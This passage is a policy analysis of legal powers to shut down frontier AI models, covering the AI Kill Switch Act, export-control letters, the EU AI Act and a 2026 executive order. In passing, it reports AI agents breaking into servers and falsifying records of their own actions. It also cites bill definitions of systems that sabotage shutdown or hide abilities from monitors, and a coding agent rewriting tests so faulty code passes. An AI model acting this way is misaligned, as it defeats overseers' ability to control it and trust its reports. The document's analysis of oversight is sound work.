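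Regulators may also want over-compliance for a worse reason. An agency gets blamed for an attack it fails to prevent, while a shutdown hurts the firm and its users, who may blame the firm. This makes the agency's incentives as one-sided as a website host's. If the law doesn't let the agency order the full shutdown it wants, it may willingly send a narrower order that it expects the firm to over-obey. The June order is at least consistent with this, since officials reportedly asked for a complete shutdown first.

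### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text dated 13 July on Lieu's website, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security would use the bill's powers through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a firm if the firm operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's earnings, a start-up with a dangerous first model could fall outside the bill until the following year. The Secretary would have to update both definitions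 annually and could close that gap.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered firms to be able to:

- stop a model from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern" that the firm or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the model down.

The rule on suspending particular users or uses matters most for narrow compliance, because it would make firms build at least some selective controls before an emergency.

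The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- behaviour by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
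- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The fourth kind is very open-ended, because the bill's examples, such as a system changing safety restrictions without permission or disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context", do not limit the definition. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Homeland Security is unlikely to shut a model down over that, but a firm can't tell from the text how serious an incident has to be. Firms must also report covered incidents within 15 days, so a cautious firm might report thousands of trivial ones.

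Yet the bill may not cover either of the two incidents its sponsors cite to justify it. The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. Amazon's researchers were probably testing Fable 5 when they found the flaw that led to the June order.

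Homeland Security could reply that the July test stopped being a test once the agents reached another company's servers. The bill supports that reply by defining red-teaming as something that happens in a "controlled environment", but it does not define "other structured testing". The posted text is dated three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so the drafters probably did not have the July attack in mind, which may explain why the bill fits it poorly.

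The bill also allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened, which makes it less preventive than some of its supporters suggest. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in Lieu's announcement that it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Such a risk matters for the rules that Homeland Security writes in advance, but it is not enough for an emergency order.

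### Which clauses would lead to narrow compliance

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order the firm to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The order could require anything from suspending a few accounts to a complete shutdown. This is better than June's order because the government could restrict risky accounts directly instead of using nationality as a proxy for risk.

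The bill also describes intermediate measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities and moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring firms to prepare these measures, although Lieu's office presents them as a graduated framework that the bill would establish. If the final rules did not require this preparation, a firm might have no way to disable a single ability when an order arrived.

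The duty to be proportionate does not apply to the firm either. If Homeland Security ordered a firm to suspend 50 accounts and the firm switched off the model for everybody, it would have complied with the order. The bill has no penalty for this and gives users no compensation.

Notifying users might help somewhat. The firm would have to tell them, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. Users could then ask why they had lost a model that the order did not require the firm to withdraw.

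The bill's penalties are more predictable than those in the June letter. A firm could owe up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The Secretary would have to give the firm a hearing first and consider its good-faith efforts to comply. Under the June letter, a firm faced the threat of prosecution and fines for each violation. A firm is more likely to risk using an imperfect selective control if the worst outcome is a daily penalty with a known maximum.

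A 30-day cure period strengthens that effect. A minor violation, or one caused by a technical defect, would not count if the firm fixed it within 30 days of discovering it. This is close to the protection for honest mistakes that the June order lacked. However, the bill does not limit how serious the defect can be, so a firm whose emergency block failed completely could argue that it had 30 days to repair it.

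The cap could also make disobedience profitable, since some models may earn more than $20 million a day. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to sue, and a firm that defied a court order would risk much more than the daily fine.

### Challenging an order

A firm could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would be treated as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so a firm might keep its model offline for a week and never learn why its request was refused.

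The firm would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill does not remove that power. But judges may hesitate to let the firm switch a model back on when officials say it is dangerous.

Only the firm could use these procedures. A hospital or security company that lost access would have to persuade the firm to act or find some other ground for a lawsuit. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders and does not require the Secretary to say what would end one. That is probably the bill's worst omission, because the lack of clear terms seems to have prolonged the June shutdown.

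In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he can reintroduce it as part of the leadership of the new Democratic House. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding new duties on those subjects.

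### Powers already in force

Commerce can still use "is informed" letters, which are fast and private. Just Security notes that they often precede broader public restrictions. Firms have fewer ways to challenge a letter than they would under Lieu's bill. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A firm can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

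The EU's AI Act has a slower procedure. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to check whether its provider is following the rules or to investigate a systemic risk, such as large-scale harm to public safety. The office can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards.

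Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may again hold a dialogue first. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Both sides then know what will end the dispute, as OpenAI and the Garante did in Italy.

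Under the Act, the Commission could use these powers only from 2 August 2026, so it could not have issued its own order in June. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 mainly postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and did not change Articles 92 and 93.

Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. The Commission can skip this step in urgent cases, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

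| | "Is informed" letter | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for action | Commerce finds an unacceptable risk from an export | A covered incident has occurred | The Commission considers action necessary and appropriate |
| Firm's right to respond first | None | None | Usually ten working days or more |
| Mildest measure | A licence requirement for one transaction | Action on one account or use | Steps to meet an existing duty |
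| Highest penalty | Prison, or fines for each violation | $20 million a day | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalty for restricting too much | None | None | None |
| End of the measure | When Commerce decides | Not stated | The provider's binding promises can close the case |

Article 93 seems better suited to a risk that develops over months than to one that could cause harm overnight. It also applies to models on the EU market, so a model still inside a company's laboratory, like the internal one in the July attack, would probably fall outside it. Recalling a hosted model has little meaning, and recalling a downloadable one is nearly impossible.

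The UK appears to have no power written specifically for AI models. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in a serious emergency if existing law is inadequate. These lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give national security directions to the businesses it regulates, such as data centres and IT service providers. Either power might support blocking British users from a model on American servers, but neither could stop the model from running.

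### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

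Trump's order ruled out using this section to create mandatory licensing for new models. Commerce then imposed a licence requirement on two new models under a different law. This was legally consistent with the order, because the promise covered only that section, but a company reading the order on 2 June had little reason to expect the letter of 12 June.

The White House met its 1 August deadline for finishing the framework but refused to disclose the contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would learn the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Even those companies saw the final version only at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it, so they essentially had to rely on memory (Axios, *Scoop*, September 2026). The framework was still unpublished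 on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

The framework reportedly applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), it excludes open models and rules out any interpretation that would restrict them after release. It also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, as one did in July.

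Technology executives met Trump at the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The arrangement is therefore voluntary and its limits are unclear, while the Commerce Department can still send a compulsory letter without warning. A firm that wants to prepare selective controls has to guess what the government might ask for.

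### Who should hold the power

Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken a similar position days before the June order, in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. Amodei accepted that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", but wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, but its acceptance of the blocking power is more credible because the power could be used against its own products.

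The Trump administration has not set out a full argument for broad executive discretion, but its preference for voluntary agreements, with export controls in reserve, implies one. The best case for this approach is that Congress cannot list every danger in advance, and a detailed public standard might reveal secret intelligence or take too long to update. Just Security was less enthusiastic, but it similarly concluded in June that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be limited to one-off private directives.

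Others oppose the power itself. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, accuses Lieu and Moran in its title of letting the government shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates what the bill allows, because the Secretary would need a covered incident and a proportionate response, and would have to defend the action in court if the firm sued. But the bill defines loss of control loosely enough to give a determined Secretary an excuse to use the power.

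These positions rest on several disagreements about facts, including how much damage a model could do before its developer stopped it. The July attack shows that agents can organise a break-in by themselves, but it is not evidence that they could do $100 billion of damage. It is also uncertain whether developers would voluntarily stop a dangerous model. Anthropic kept Fable 5 running after officials telephoned in June, and whether that looks reckless or sensible depends on whether the officials were right about the flaw.

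People also disagree about whether officials can judge a technical danger within hours. The government and Anthropic still dispute how serious Amazon's findings were. Until the government publishes its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was a good one made under pressure or a mistake.

People also disagree about how likely officials are to abuse the power. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Both suggest favouritism, but two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that they were only retaliating against Anthropic.

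### Lessons for drafting

A law should require firms to prepare selective controls before an emergency and test them regularly. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to listed organisations quickly once account controls were enough. But firms may build controls that suit only the previous crisis. In July the agents also studied how to falsify records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A tool that finds dangerous accounts by reading such records could therefore fail in an emergency.

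The authority should order the least restrictive measure that works and say that the firm need not do more. OpenAI's block in Italy matched the reach of the Garante's order and left ChatGPT running everywhere else. In a fast-moving emergency, however, nobody may know which measure will work, and trying several weak ones could waste hours. A sensible compromise would allow a complete shutdown for, say, 24 hours, after which officials would have to narrow it or justify keeping it. The shutdown order should state that it covers every user, so that the firm doesn't have to guess.

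Every order needs conditions for ending it, like the Garante's list of measures for ChatGPT. But conditions can end an order too soon, for instance if a new classifier blocks a known jailbreak and attackers switch to another. An expiry date that officials can extend by giving written reasons reduces that risk, although they may come to renew orders automatically.

Vetted defenders should normally keep access. Commerce's list of 26 June shows that the government can approve such a group, and Willison argues that unequal access to models is already making it harder to secure software. The exemption makes sense when outsiders might misuse a model, but much less when the model itself is acting against instructions, because even a trustworthy customer may not be able to control it. An attacker may also have got into a vetted organisation's account. The authority should therefore be able to suspend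 individual defenders' access, and to suspend access for all of them if the model is out of control.

Finally, an independent reviewer should examine both the order and the firm's response. Lieu's bill would require the government to check that the firm had obeyed, and the Secretary to report to Congress on the incident and the order. It would not require anyone to count the lawful users who lost access or assess whether a narrower measure would have worked.

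The July investigation shows how hard an independent review can be. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which excluded a later compromise of its own systems, and could remove non-public information from their report. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They still learned a great deal and praised OpenAI's openness.

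A legal right of access would remove some of those limits, and Lieu's bill would help by making firms preserve the model's weights and operating records. Reviewers could still be unable to see why officials acted if the reasons depend on secret intelligence. A harsh review might make the next official hesitate during a real attack, so reviewers should judge the decision by what officials could have known at the time.
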